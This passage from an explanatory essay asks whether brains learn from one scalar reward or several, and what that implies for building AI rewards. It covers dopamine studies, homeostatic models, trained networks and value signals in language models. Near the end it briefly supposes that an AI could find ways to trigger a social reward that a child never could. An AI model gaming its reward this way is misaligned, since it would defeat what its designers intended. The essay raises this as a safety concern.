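Sripada replies that even "value-free" algorithms depend on a common currency but use it at a different time. A **decision-phase currency** compares the options when the agent chooses. A **learning-phase currency** compares outcomes while the agent learns, and the agent doesn't need it again when choosing. In the worked example, the agent had to subtract 2 from 3 to get the change of 0.05. If one action had produced food and the other water, it would have needed both in the same units. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency, so signs of such algorithms in the brain support the common-currency view.

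Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, and an agent that has learned this has in effect learned what maximises its expected winnings. This argument is weaker because, by Sripada's own definition, a common currency has to represent how much the options are worth or how much they differ in worth. Three probabilities of one third don't do that, and neither do the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the juice example.

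The argument about training describes the standard algorithms fairly, and Hayden and Niv largely concede it. But those algorithms all use a scalar reward because researchers define the standard reinforcement-learning problem with one. Whether a brain learns from such a reward is a separate, empirical question.

An animal could also trade off food and water without any signal for their combined worth. Suppose it separately compares the food and water it gets from an action with the amounts it expected, and adjusts its preference for the action after each comparison. For simplicity, let each adjustment be the difference times a learning rate. If the action brings 1 unit more food and 2 units less water than expected, and the learning rates are 0.1 for food and 0.03 for water, the preference rises by 0.1 and falls by 0.06, for a net rise of 0.04.

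The two rates imply that a unit of food counts for a little over three units of water. This exchange rate exists even though no neuron in this animal has to signal what the food and water are worth together. The two errors are combined only in the preference. Something similar may happen with good and bad outcomes. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* mentions evidence that people learn about rewards and punishments in separate streams and combine them only when they choose.

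Lak and colleagues found that dopamine responses to different juices fitted a single scale of value, which is some direct evidence that the brain uses a common currency in learning. But the common-currency hypothesis is usually about how brains choose, and a currency used only in learning doesn't support it. An engineer could train the Hungry-Thirsty robot with an actor-critic method and then delete the critic and the reward function. The robot would behave just as before, although no remaining part of it would represent the value of a meal.

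On this point the two sides are closer than they look, because Hayden and Niv's doubts are mainly about the moment of choice.

### Dopamine that reinforces repetition

An agent can also learn by repeating itself. Hayden and Niv cite *Habits without values* (2019), by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, among models of choice that don't involve valuation. Sripada describes habit mechanisms that select each action in proportion to how often the agent has taken it before. This kind of learning doesn't depend on an action's results, unlike policy optimisation, which Bennett, Niv and Langdon propose in *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021) as a minimal model of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions.

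A learner that repeats past actions can use an **action prediction error**, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. Suppose a mouse hears a high tone and goes left, which the learner had given a probability of 0.5. The action taken counts as 1, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.55, whether or not the mouse finds water on the left. Once the prediction reaches 0.9, going left produces an error of only 0.1.

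Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal of this kind in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on one side if most were low and on the other if most were high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward. In the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The size of the rise fitted an action prediction error:

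- It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning.
- It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice in response to the same sound.
- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound.
- It didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

The last result needs some caution. Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice because probes aimed at the tail had picked up responses to reward, which earlier studies hadn't found there. They checked the probe's position in six of the eight. Excluding these mice makes it less striking that the remaining recordings showed little response to reward. The tail also responded to threats in some of the same mice, so its dopamine probably carries more than action prediction errors.

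The experiments that manipulated the signal are more persuasive. When the researchers raised dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a particular choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice as the session went on. The stimulation had no immediate effect on the trials in which it was given, so the dopamine seems to have caused learning rather than just triggering a movement. Raising dopamine when the mice learned the result of their choice had no effect. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, as they might have if it had felt rewarding or unpleasant.

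This kind of learning isn't enough on its own. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because that was what it had done before. A learner with only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one with both kinds of error mastered it faster. The results in mice were consistent with this. Disabling cells in the tail had little effect early in training but a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. Mice that lost the tail, or its dopamine supply, before training learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance.

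Reward seems to establish the right choice, and repetition then stores it. A stored choice can outlast the reason for it, but storage also protects useful choices from short runs of bad luck. According to research that Greenstreet and colleagues cite, such associations last more than 100 days without reinforcement in the corresponding region of the primate brain.

Sripada expects a common currency to reappear when two systems like these disagree. Suppose one estimates that A is worth 12 and B is worth 4, while the other only recommends B. A brain can't compare a number with a recommendation, but it could estimate the value of relying on each system from its past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which higher stakes led people to plan more, but only where planning improved their accuracy.

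Greenstreet and colleagues' model suggests that control can also shift without any such comparison. In the model, preferences learned from reward fade once rewards stop being surprising, and associations built by repetition take over. This may explain a practised choice between two ports, but it doesn't explain how people decide when to plan. Sripada acknowledges that the evidence on that question isn't decisive.

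Dopamine might even carry a signal for learning from both reward and repetition. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, modelled how the striatum could learn from actions that other parts of the brain select. In their model, dopamine has to combine a reward prediction error with a form of action prediction error. They report a key sign of this combination in dopamine recordings from the dorsolateral striatum during spontaneous behaviour.

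### Value-free is not reward-free

Researchers apply the label "value-free" both to learners that need reward and to learners that don't:

| Learner | Values it stores | Does it learn from reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value learner | One for each action in each state | Yes |
| Actor-critic | One for each state, in the critic | Yes |
| Simple policy gradient | None, except perhaps an average reward as a baseline | Yes |
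| Repetition by action prediction error | None | No |

The evidence makes it plausible that animals make some choices, especially well-practised ones, without representing values at the moment of choosing. Trained mice relied on the tail of the striatum to choose correctly, and the dopamine signal that drove learning there showed little sign of encoding reward. The human studies are less clear, because relative values explain several of the results at least as well as a policy does.

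None of this evidence shows that animals can learn what is good for them without reward. The mice acquired their habits while working for water, and the simulated learner that had only action prediction errors never mastered the task. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the stored associations reflect long-term value, because the mice first took those actions to get reward. We also can't tell from the habits whether that reward was a single number, since an animal that learned from separate errors for food and water could end up with the same preferences as one that learned from their sum.

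## Do animals pursue one reward or several?

We can't tell from an animal's habits whether it learned from one reward or several, so it helps to ask where its reward comes from. The animal's own body and brain produce the reward, and natural selection has shaped both.

### Evolution's objective and an animal's drives

In a loose sense, evolution has a single objective, because it favours animals that leave more descendants. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the animals don't share this objective. A squirrel doesn't have to represent reproduction as a goal. It has hunger, thirst, a sex drive and a need for contact with other squirrels, and it reproduces as a result of satisfying them. Even a single drive can have several parts. Taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors that monitor the blood all affect how much an animal wants salt.

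How much an animal wants each thing also depends on its needs. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, warmth is more rewarding to a cold one, and even seawater tastes good to an animal short of sodium. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the vmPFC may represent something like a common currency. But they point out that the exchange rate between this currency and the animal's drives keeps changing, which they think limits any account with a single objective.

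They also argue that one reward signal couldn't combine needs with different time scales, such as pain, which requires an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. That seems too strong, because a reward function could give a burn a large penalty immediately and hunger a small one that grows. Combining the two would be harder if the animal discounted them at different rates, because a single reward with one constant discount factor could not, in general, reproduce both.

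Vamplew and colleagues add that even if someone found a universal reward signal in the brain, evolution would still have hard-coded it to serve several objectives. By that standard, the health assistant from the first section also has several objectives, although it receives one number. This part of the dispute is mostly about what "several objectives" means. The factual question is whether an animal combines its needs before it learns or keeps them separate until it chooses.

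### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto, who devised the Hungry-Thirsty domain, used simulations to study how evolution might choose a reward. They distinguished an agent's fitness, which measures how well its life went, from the reward it learns from. They trained agents on each of many reward functions and compared the agents' fitness. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads to the highest average fitness.

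In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, fitness depended only on how much time the agent spent not hungry. The best reward function also depended on thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. In another simulation, an agent gained fitness only by eating food from boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, so it had already learned to open them when the food arrived.

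These extra rewards compensate for the agent's limits. An agent that could work out the best behaviour immediately would do at least as well if its reward were fitness itself. A real animal has a short life and learns slowly, so it benefits from rewards that arrive early. Vamplew and colleagues similarly suggest that the taste of a nutrient gives an animal immediate feedback about a benefit that comes much later.

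This is a good explanation of why an animal might find food, sex or play rewarding without caring about its number of descendants. But all the agents in these simulations learned from a scalar reward, and a single number can reward eating, drinking and opening boxes, so this isn't an argument for a vector reward.

### Reducing one total deficit

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes a single numerical reward that changes with an animal's needs. The model is based on **homeostasis**, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point. It combines the distances from all the set points into one total, called drive, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces drive.

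One simple version squares each deficit and adds up the results. An animal with a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 2 has a total deficit of 36 + 4 = 40. Suppose that a portion of food cuts hunger by 2 and a portion of water cuts thirst by 2:

| Hunger and thirst | Animal takes | Total before | Total after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | Food | 40 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 20 |
| 6 and 2 | Water | 40 | 36 + 0 = 36 | 4 |
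| 2 and 6 | Food | 40 | 0 + 36 = 36 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | Water | 40 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 20 |

Two animals can have the same objective even if food is worth five times as much as water to the hungry one and a fifth as much to the thirsty one. So a changing exchange rate between food and water doesn't show that an animal has more than one objective. But the animal's state has to include its hunger and thirst, or the reward won't be Markov.

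Because of the squares, overshooting the set point also reduces the reward. If thirst is 2, a drink of 2 units earns a reward of 4. A drink of 4 units earns nothing, because it leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below. A drink of 6 units earns −12.

In the general version, the model raises each deficit to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. When n > m > 1, a strong need reduces the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, relieving a thirst of 2 earns a reward of 4 if the animal isn't hungry, but only about 0.2 if it has a hunger of 6. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

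They also prove that, if an animal discounts future rewards, the policy that collects the most reward is the one that minimises its discounted deficits over time. Discounting makes it better to eat now, because without it an animal whose total deficit falls from 40 to 20 would earn 20 whether it ate now or after a long period of hunger.

This definition makes reward less circular. Hayden and Niv objected that experimenters can check a value only against choices, but a physiologist can measure blood sugar without watching what an animal chooses. Reward is still only partly independent of choices, because the model doesn't specify the set points or the powers m and n, which researchers may have to estimate from behaviour.

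The reward can't be the actual reduction in deficit, either. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. They conclude that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the deficit, which could also explain why animals seek saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

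To explain why animals overeat rich food, one model adds a reward bonus for tasty food that doesn't depend on need. The simulated agent then keeps eating past its set point. The bonus may be realistic, but with it, maximising reward no longer guarantees a stable body.

### A sudden need for salt

Even if an animal's reward changes correctly with its needs, its learned values can be out of date. They summarize past rewards, many of which the animal may have received when its needs were different.

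Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when a need changes suddenly. They trained 12 rats with three levers. When one lever slid into the cage, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats didn't have to press the levers. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

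After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deprivation. The next day they presented the levers again, without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They hadn't tasted salt since the injections, and had only ever found it disgusting at this concentration. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt levels had recovered, their attraction to the salt lever faded.

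A learner that stores one total for each lever can't do this. If training has left the salt lever with a value of −4, that value can rise only after a positive prediction error, and the rats received no salt during the crucial test to produce one. Including bodily needs in the learner's state doesn't solve the problem, because a simple learner must still encounter each combination of lever and need to learn its value. The rats had never been short of salt before, so they couldn't have learned the salt lever's value in that state. A similar test with hunger would be less conclusive, because laboratory rats have all been hungry before.

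Perhaps the brain stores one total but adjusts it to the current need. Multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative value positive, since doubling −4 gives −8. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which Robinson and Berridge use to explain their results, adds a term that depends on bodily state. If this term rises from 0 to 7, the salt lever's value rises from −4 to 3. But the brain has to apply the change only to the salt lever, or the rats would also have become keener on the lever that predicted nothing.

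In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant that taste was. An animal with this knowledge can re-evaluate the taste when its needs change. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this by predicting the outcome of each action and then calculating how much that outcome would reduce the current deficit. So a scalar reward can account for the rats' behavior in the salt test, provided the animal predicts outcomes and not just their past value.

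Animals don't always adjust this quickly. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats wouldn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. They suggest that these rats relied on memories of what their actions had been worth, and that a distinctive cue like the lever helps rats adjust quickly. Dayan and Berridge note that animals sometimes keep responding to a cue for food that has become worthless to them, especially after long training. Animals probably use both stored totals and predictions of specific outcomes.

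### A separate value for each need

The model in *Reward Bases* offers another way to pass the salt test. It splits reward into a few basic kinds, such as food, water and salt, and learns a separate value for each with its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

Here rᵢ is the amount of reward of kind i. When the animal chooses, it multiplies each value by a weight, mᵢ, for its current need, and adds up the results:

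V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose an animal has learned to expect 5 units of water and 1 of food at a lake, and 4 units of food but no water in a field. It learned this when it was hungry:

| Current weights | Lake | Field | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1, water 0.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Field |
| Food 0.2, water 1 | 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Lake |

When the animal becomes thirsty, it can switch to the lake immediately. An animal that stored only the totals, 2 and 4, would still go to the field, because it wouldn't know how much of each total came from water. If the weights never changed, the two animals would learn the same total values, so experiments that keep needs constant can't tell them apart.

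Storing separate values doesn't let an animal adjust immediately to a new need if the weights are applied during learning. *Reward Bases* discusses an earlier model that also kept a separate value for each need, but multiplied each reward by the need at the time the animal received it. Under that model, the animal would have stored 1 for the lake's water instead of 5, and its choice wouldn't have changed until it had drunk there again while thirsty.

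The salt weight is negative when a rat's body has too much salt and positive when it has too little. If a lever predicts 4 units of salt, the lever's value rises from −4 to 4 when the weight changes from −1 to 1. The rat doesn't need to have tasted salt in its new state, but it needs a built-in salt value and a body that sets the right weight. The developers think this is plausible for nutrients that matter for survival.

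Storing a few separate values also takes little memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, the Reward Bases model stored 108 numbers. The successor representation, which records how often each square is likely to follow every other square, stored 1,296 and performed about equally well. But the successor representation can adapt to any change in reward, while the Reward Bases model can adapt only to new weights on the kinds of reward it already distinguishes.

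Some learning seems to require more than a few separate values. Dayan and Berridge cite evidence that pairing a cue for a food with illness can make an animal dislike the food itself, even though the food was absent during the pairing. The cue must have brought that particular food to mind. A value for food in general wouldn't be specific enough, and changing the animal's hunger wouldn't produce a dislike of one food. Reward Bases is proposed as an older and simpler system that works alongside predictions of specific outcomes like this one.

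The simplest version of the model also learns too well when a need is absent. In an experiment the developers cite, fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than an equally tasty one they had encountered when full. The developers therefore let need affect the speed of learning as well as choice. When a need has a weight of zero, the revised model learns nothing. Dayan and Berridge cite earlier experiments that are hard to reconcile with this, in which rats learned about cues for salt when salt had no particular value to them. However, the weight in those experiments may not have been exactly zero.

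### Dopamine neurons that prefer juice or banana

If the brain learns separate values, individual dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about some kinds of reward than others. In the strictest version of the model, each neuron signals errors about only one kind of reward. In a looser version, each neuron signals its own mixture of these errors, and a simulated network could still learn the right values from the mixtures.

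The developers tested this prediction on the 19 neurons from Lak and colleagues' comparison of juice with banana. On each trial, the monkey saw one of five pictures, each predicting a different reward: 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 ml of juice, or 0.3 or 1.5 g of banana. Its two favourites were the largest amounts of juice and banana. If all dopamine neurons signalled the same error, those that responded strongly to one favourite should have responded strongly to the other. The correlation between the two responses was close to zero and slightly negative. When the developers shuffled the trials between the two favourites 1,000 times, the correlation was higher in every shuffle.

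All 19 neurons fired more as the value of the predicted reward increased, but in seven of them the size of the increase depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. Only about one neuron would be expected to show this difference by chance. One neuron fell below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for 1.5 g of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. This makes sense if the neuron mainly signalled prediction errors about liquid, because banana provides less liquid than the average reward in the experiment. Most neurons responded to both kinds of reward to some degree, which fits the looser version of the model better than the strict one.

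The developers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single monkey. The neurons were also responding to the pictures, not to the juice and banana themselves, so the feature-specific model might explain the evidence with a scalar reward if some neurons mainly received predictions about food and others predictions about drink. And because the monkey's needs didn't change in a controlled way, the recordings can't show whether the brain applies the weights at the moment of choice.

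Other recordings show that dopamine does depend on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks than sugar had. A scalar reward that depends on bodily state could explain this too. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's approach to such responses.

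Responses to cues are more informative because they depend on stored predictions. *Reward Bases* describes an experiment in which rats pressed one lever for food and another for sugar water. After the rats had had their fill of one reward, its lever produced a smaller dopamine response than the other lever on the first trial. A simple learner that stored only one total value for each lever would have had to receive the reward again before its response changed. The immediate change could mean that the rats stored a separate value for each kind of reward, or that they predicted which reward the lever would bring.

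The evidence for separate teaching signals is stronger in fruit flies. Different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and they connect mostly to output neurons in their own compartment of the fly's learning centre. This closely matches the strict version of the model and shows that a brain can learn from several rewards, but a monkey's brain might work differently.

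### Several values in one comparison

An animal that learns from several rewards can still choose on a single scale. In the lake example, the thirsty animal stores separate values for water and food but compares totals of 5.2 and 0.8 when it chooses. These totals are a common currency in Sripada's decision-phase sense. Separate dopamine prediction errors for food and water would therefore be evidence against a scalar reward, but not against the common-currency hypothesis.

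Conversely, an actor-critic agent learns from one reward but chooses without comparing values. So the number of rewards an animal learns from doesn't settle whether it compares its options on a single scale.

The brain might also avoid adding values together by acting only on the most urgent need. It would still have to compare the urgency of hunger with that of thirst, but it wouldn't need a total for each option. An experimenter could distinguish this from a weighted sum by offering a thirsty animal a choice between 5 units of water with 1 of food and 4.9 units of water with 4 of food. With the weights above, the totals are 5.2 and 5.7, so an animal that adds would take the second option, while one that considered only its thirst would take the first. The monkeys in Schultz's laboratory did trade one part of a bundle against another, but trading one juice for another mostly concerns the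 same need.

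## Can findings about brains settle how an AI's reward should be built?

Both sides of the dispute over AI rewards have cited the brain as evidence. One side argues that a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, because brains are intelligent and compare options on one scale. The other side argues that it is not enough, because brains have many objectives. Both arguments need extra premises to get from what neuroscientists can observe, such as a pattern of firing during a choice or an animal's drive to drink, to a claim about the signal that trains a learner.

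### From one scale to one reward

The argument from a single scale assumes that any agent choosing on one scale must have learned from one reward. The animal in the lake example is a counterexample, because it learned separate values for food and water but compared totals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, describe AI agents that work the same way. These agents learn from a vector reward, and an internal utility function produces one number per action when they choose.

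Even if neuroscientists got round this problem by showing that one scalar signal reaches every part of the brain that learns, they wouldn't have shown that the signal is enough on its own. A brain also starts life with wiring that evolution shaped, and the rats that learned which neutral cue followed which apparently did so without any reward.

Vamplew and colleagues, who favour vector rewards, accept part of this. They hold that finding a single reward signal in the brain wouldn't establish the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They use this point against Silver, but it also limits what they can conclude from brains. They argue that no known brain chemical or region could plausibly be a universal reward signal, and they count this in favour of vector rewards. If finding such a signal would be no evidence for the hypothesis, failing to find one can't be evidence against it. They could reply that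 finding one would be weak evidence but not proof, in which case its absence is also only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### From many objectives to many rewards

The opposing argument relies on the fact that animals want many things, such as food, water and company. As the homeostatic model showed, a single number can represent the reward for meeting several needs, so having many drives doesn't imply a vector reward. And if animals do learn from a vector reward, that shows only that a vector can work.

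"Objective" can also refer to something other than a drive. Vamplew and colleagues cite AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, which has three kinds of brief dopamine signal. One carries reward prediction errors for basic goals, and another carries them for carrying out movements. The third carries errors for supervised learning, in which a circuit learns from a correct answer instead of a reward. Vamplew and colleagues count these as separate processes with their own objectives.

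An objective in this sense is whatever a circuit learns to improve, and an AI agent with a scalar reward can have several objectives. An actor-critic agent has two, because the actor learns to collect reward while the critic learns to predict it accurately. So Byrnes's three signals, if they exist, don't show that the brain has three rewards.

Evolution might seem to support Silver, since its single objective has produced animals with many drives, but the comparison is loose because natural selection works on populations over many generations, while a reward trains an individual learner. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward could develop its own internal rewards, as animals developed drives. They object that the agent would have to change its own internal structure, and that it is more practical for designers to build in several objectives from the start. That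 is a reasonable point about engineering, but it doesn't show that one reward is not enough.

### Networks with a known reward

Nobody knows exactly what reward trained an animal, so researchers can't check a guess they make about it from the animal's neurons. Researchers choose the reward for an artificial network and can record every unit in it. Several groups have trained networks on economic choices like those that monkeys make.

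Song, Yang and Wang (2017) used a policy-gradient method to train recurrent neural networks on Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's juice task, in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*. A decision network chose the juice. A separate value network, the critic, learned to predict the reward from the decision network's activity and choices. Roughly 60% of the active units in the value network tracked the value of an offer, 20% the value of the chosen juice and 20% the choice alone. Researchers report the same three groups of cells in the monkey OFC.

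But the value network played no part in choosing. Finding these cells in an animal therefore doesn't show that the animal chooses with them. Song and colleagues suggest this may explain why damage to the OFC sometimes impairs learning but not performing a familiar task. It can't be the whole explanation, because electrical stimulation of the OFC does shift monkeys' choices.

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) put the actor and critic in one network of 256 units. They trained 20 such networks on five tasks, including gambles, bundles of goods and choices among three goods. The inputs gave the amount and probability of each good but not its worth, which the networks had to learn from a scalar reward. The reward for choosing a good was its amount multiplied by a fixed worth, if the gamble succeeded, and the penalty for responding too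 early was 1.

All 20 networks developed the same three groups of units. When the researchers removed the connections among a network's units, information about value survived but the network could no longer choose. This fits the idea that a circuit works out values first and then compares them. But the training encouraged the units to represent value, because the critic had to predict reward from the same units that the actor used to choose. The threshold for counting a unit as selective was also low. A variable needed to explain only 0.5% of the variation in the unit's activity, and the relationship had to be statistically significant.

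In *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018) trained a smaller network to choose between two gambles. It had three hidden layers of 20 units and one output for each gamble. After each choice, training reduced the gap between the chosen gamble's output and the reward. Across 300 versions, the network picked the better gamble about 85% of the time, close to monkeys' accuracy on similar tasks.

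The researchers then looked for units that responded equally to gambles of equal expected value, such as a 10% chance of 1.6 and an 80% chance of 0.2, which are both worth 0.16 on average. They found none. The network fully combined size with probability only at its outputs, where it selected a gamble.

| Network | Training signal | Value code |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | One scalar reward | OFC-like cells in a network that doesn't choose |
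| Battista and colleagues | One scalar reward | OFC-like cells in the network that chooses |
| Balasubramani and colleagues | One scalar reward | No common-currency code in any single hidden unit |

Padoa-Schioppa worked on one of these networks and Hayden on another, so each side of the OFC dispute now has a trained network that fits its theory. Part of the disagreement comes from using different tests. Battista and colleagues looked for units whose activity correlated with value, while Balasubramani and colleagues required equal responses to equal values. A unit can easily pass the first test and fail the second. In Balasubramani and colleagues' network, more than 80% of units tracked the size of the reward, its probability, the position of the offer and the choice.

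### Reading the reward from the network

All three networks learned from a scalar reward, so a scalar reward doesn't guarantee any particular value code. The vector-reward agent described earlier would have a common currency by design. Someone who saw only the value code therefore couldn't tell whether the reward had been one number or a list. A fairer test would be to train otherwise identical networks on scalar and vector rewards, then check whether someone who didn't know which was which could tell them apart.

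Researchers can sometimes recover some features of the reward from a trained network, such as the exchange rate between goods. Song and colleagues set the reward so that one unit of juice A was worth 2.2 units of juice B, and the network's choices implied a rate of 2.0. When they set the rate at 4.1, the choices implied 4.0. Battista and colleagues trained another 50 networks, varying the worth of one good. The strength of the connections that carried the amount of that good closely followed its worth as inferred from the network's choices (R² of 0.84).

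The reward's attitude to risk is harder to infer from a network's choices. Battista and colleagues' reward was risk-neutral, and so were their networks on average, but individual networks became mildly risk-averse or risk-seeking. Under the reward, a 50% chance of 10 units was worth 5 certain units, but the two most extreme networks chose as if it were worth about 4.4 and 5.7. An observer who inferred the reward from these choices would reach a different wrong answer for each network. The researchers attribute the differences to chance, such as the random connection strengths at the start of training.

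It can even be hard to tell whether a learner has values at all, because researchers can mistake neurons that encode a policy for action-value neurons, as *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* confirms. The three OFC-like groups of units also seem easy to produce. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* reports them in another kind of artificial network, which combines gains and losses and adapts to their range. Perhaps they are common because a unit has little else to track in a choice between two offers.

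### Value signals in language models

Language models are a harder case because they do many kinds of tasks and go through several stages of training. They first learn to predict text, and developers then usually train them further on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers.

Some findings about language models look like evidence of a common scale. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's support for or opposition to 175 statements about values to identify one axis in its internal activity. Pushing the activity along that axis also changed the model's judgements of sentiment, a different task. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the activity of two models that predicts which of two tasks they will choose.

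A value signal can do something other than compare options. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on conversations in which an assistant tried to guess a hidden rule for editing a paragraph. They compared the model's activity just before and just after the assistant satisfied the rule, and called the difference a value axis. Shifting the model's activity up this axis made it less likely to backtrack on mathematics problems, and shifting it down made backtracking more likely.

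The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word. The share of tests in which the preferred word scored highest on the axis rose from 21% to 36%, although the training didn't require the model to estimate value. But raising the value of a word in the user's list of options didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing rather than how desirable the word is. So training can shift a value-like signal even when it isn't designed to, and the model may not use that signal to compare options.

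Naming parts of an AI after parts of the brain can make the two look more alike than they are. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" that predict expected reward and "dopamine neurons" that track prediction errors, both named by analogy with the brain. Their experiments may well reveal a real similarity, but the shared names are not evidence of it.

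Choices alone are even weaker evidence about the mechanism. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a utility function fits the choices of more capable language models better. That establishes what Sripada calls a formal common currency, but the models could still be like Friedman's billiards player and only choose as if they had a single scale of value.

Examining a model's internal activity helps, but it may not settle the question. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses work by Ren and colleagues, who asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. A simple readout of internal activity predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a utility model fitted directly to them. Williams argues that this evidence doesn't distinguish something like pleasure from a preference, a value judgement or role-play.

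### Better arguments from biology

Biology can still give engineers useful evidence. A brain is an **existence proof**, an example that shows something is possible. If the human brain learned from a scalar reward, it would refute the claim that no agent with a scalar reward could develop social intelligence. That would matter in this dispute because Vamplew and colleagues argue that several objectives explain social intelligence and sophisticated language far more naturally than one does.

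But an existence proof applies to the whole system. A human brain develops in a body, over many years and among other people, so its success doesn't show which parts of that system an engineer could leave out. Its success also doesn't show how to build the reward. Vamplew and colleagues note that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone build a signal that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

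If evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution independently, that would be stronger evidence that the solution is a good one. Sripada gives a reason to expect this in the "How else?" argument, claiming that value is an efficient way to encode trade-offs between many goods. For example, an animal that stored an exchange rate for every pair among 20 goods would need 190 rates, but if it stored a value for each good, it would need only 20 values.

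This is a good argument for comparing options on one scale, but it applies just as well to an agent that learned from a vector reward. The convergence also may not be very independent, since neuroeconomists took the idea of value from economics and many of their learning models from AI. The agreement among Battista and colleagues' 20 networks shows only that the same training tends to produce the same solution.

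Brains and computers also face different constraints. Balasubramani and colleagues point out that brains can evolve only along certain routes, and that different designs can produce the same behaviour. An animal also has to keep its body fed, watered and warm, whereas an AI has such needs only if a designer creates them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a Go-playing program may have just one clear objective. A solution that evolved to manage hunger and thirst is a good guide for engineers only when they face a similar problem.

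### Which social rewards does the brain have?

Byrnes has argued that the useful question for AI safety is instead how the brain's innate drives work. He separates the parts of the brain that learn during life from the older circuits that supply these drives. Some of the drives are social and help explain why people care about friends, want approval or feel bad when someone else suffers. If researchers understood those circuits, the designers of an AI that learned as a brain does would have a working example of rewards that lead a learner to care about people.

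This argument avoids the main mistake in the other two, which is to infer the number of rewards from how an animal chooses. It concerns the content of the reward, and knowing that would be useful whether the social circuits feed into one total or send separate signals.

Nobody yet understands the relevant brain circuits well enough to copy them. Even if they were fully described, the same rewards might produce different motives in an AI. A child depends on other people for years and has roughly the same abilities as its peers. An AI might be in neither situation, and it could find ways to trigger a social reward that a child never could.

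Human social motives are also an imperfect model for AI, since they include envy and the desire for status, and people with normal social drives can be cruel or dishonest. Designers could try to leave some drives out, but they would need to know which of the remaining drives depended on the ones they removed. They would also have to decide whose motives to aim for, since values differ between individuals and cultures, as Vamplew and colleagues point out.

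Byrnes's proposal also depends on how developers build AI. Language models learn a lot about human social life from text, without an infant's innate drives. Byrnes's question matters most for systems that, like animals, learn mainly from their own rewards.

### What the common-currency view would imply

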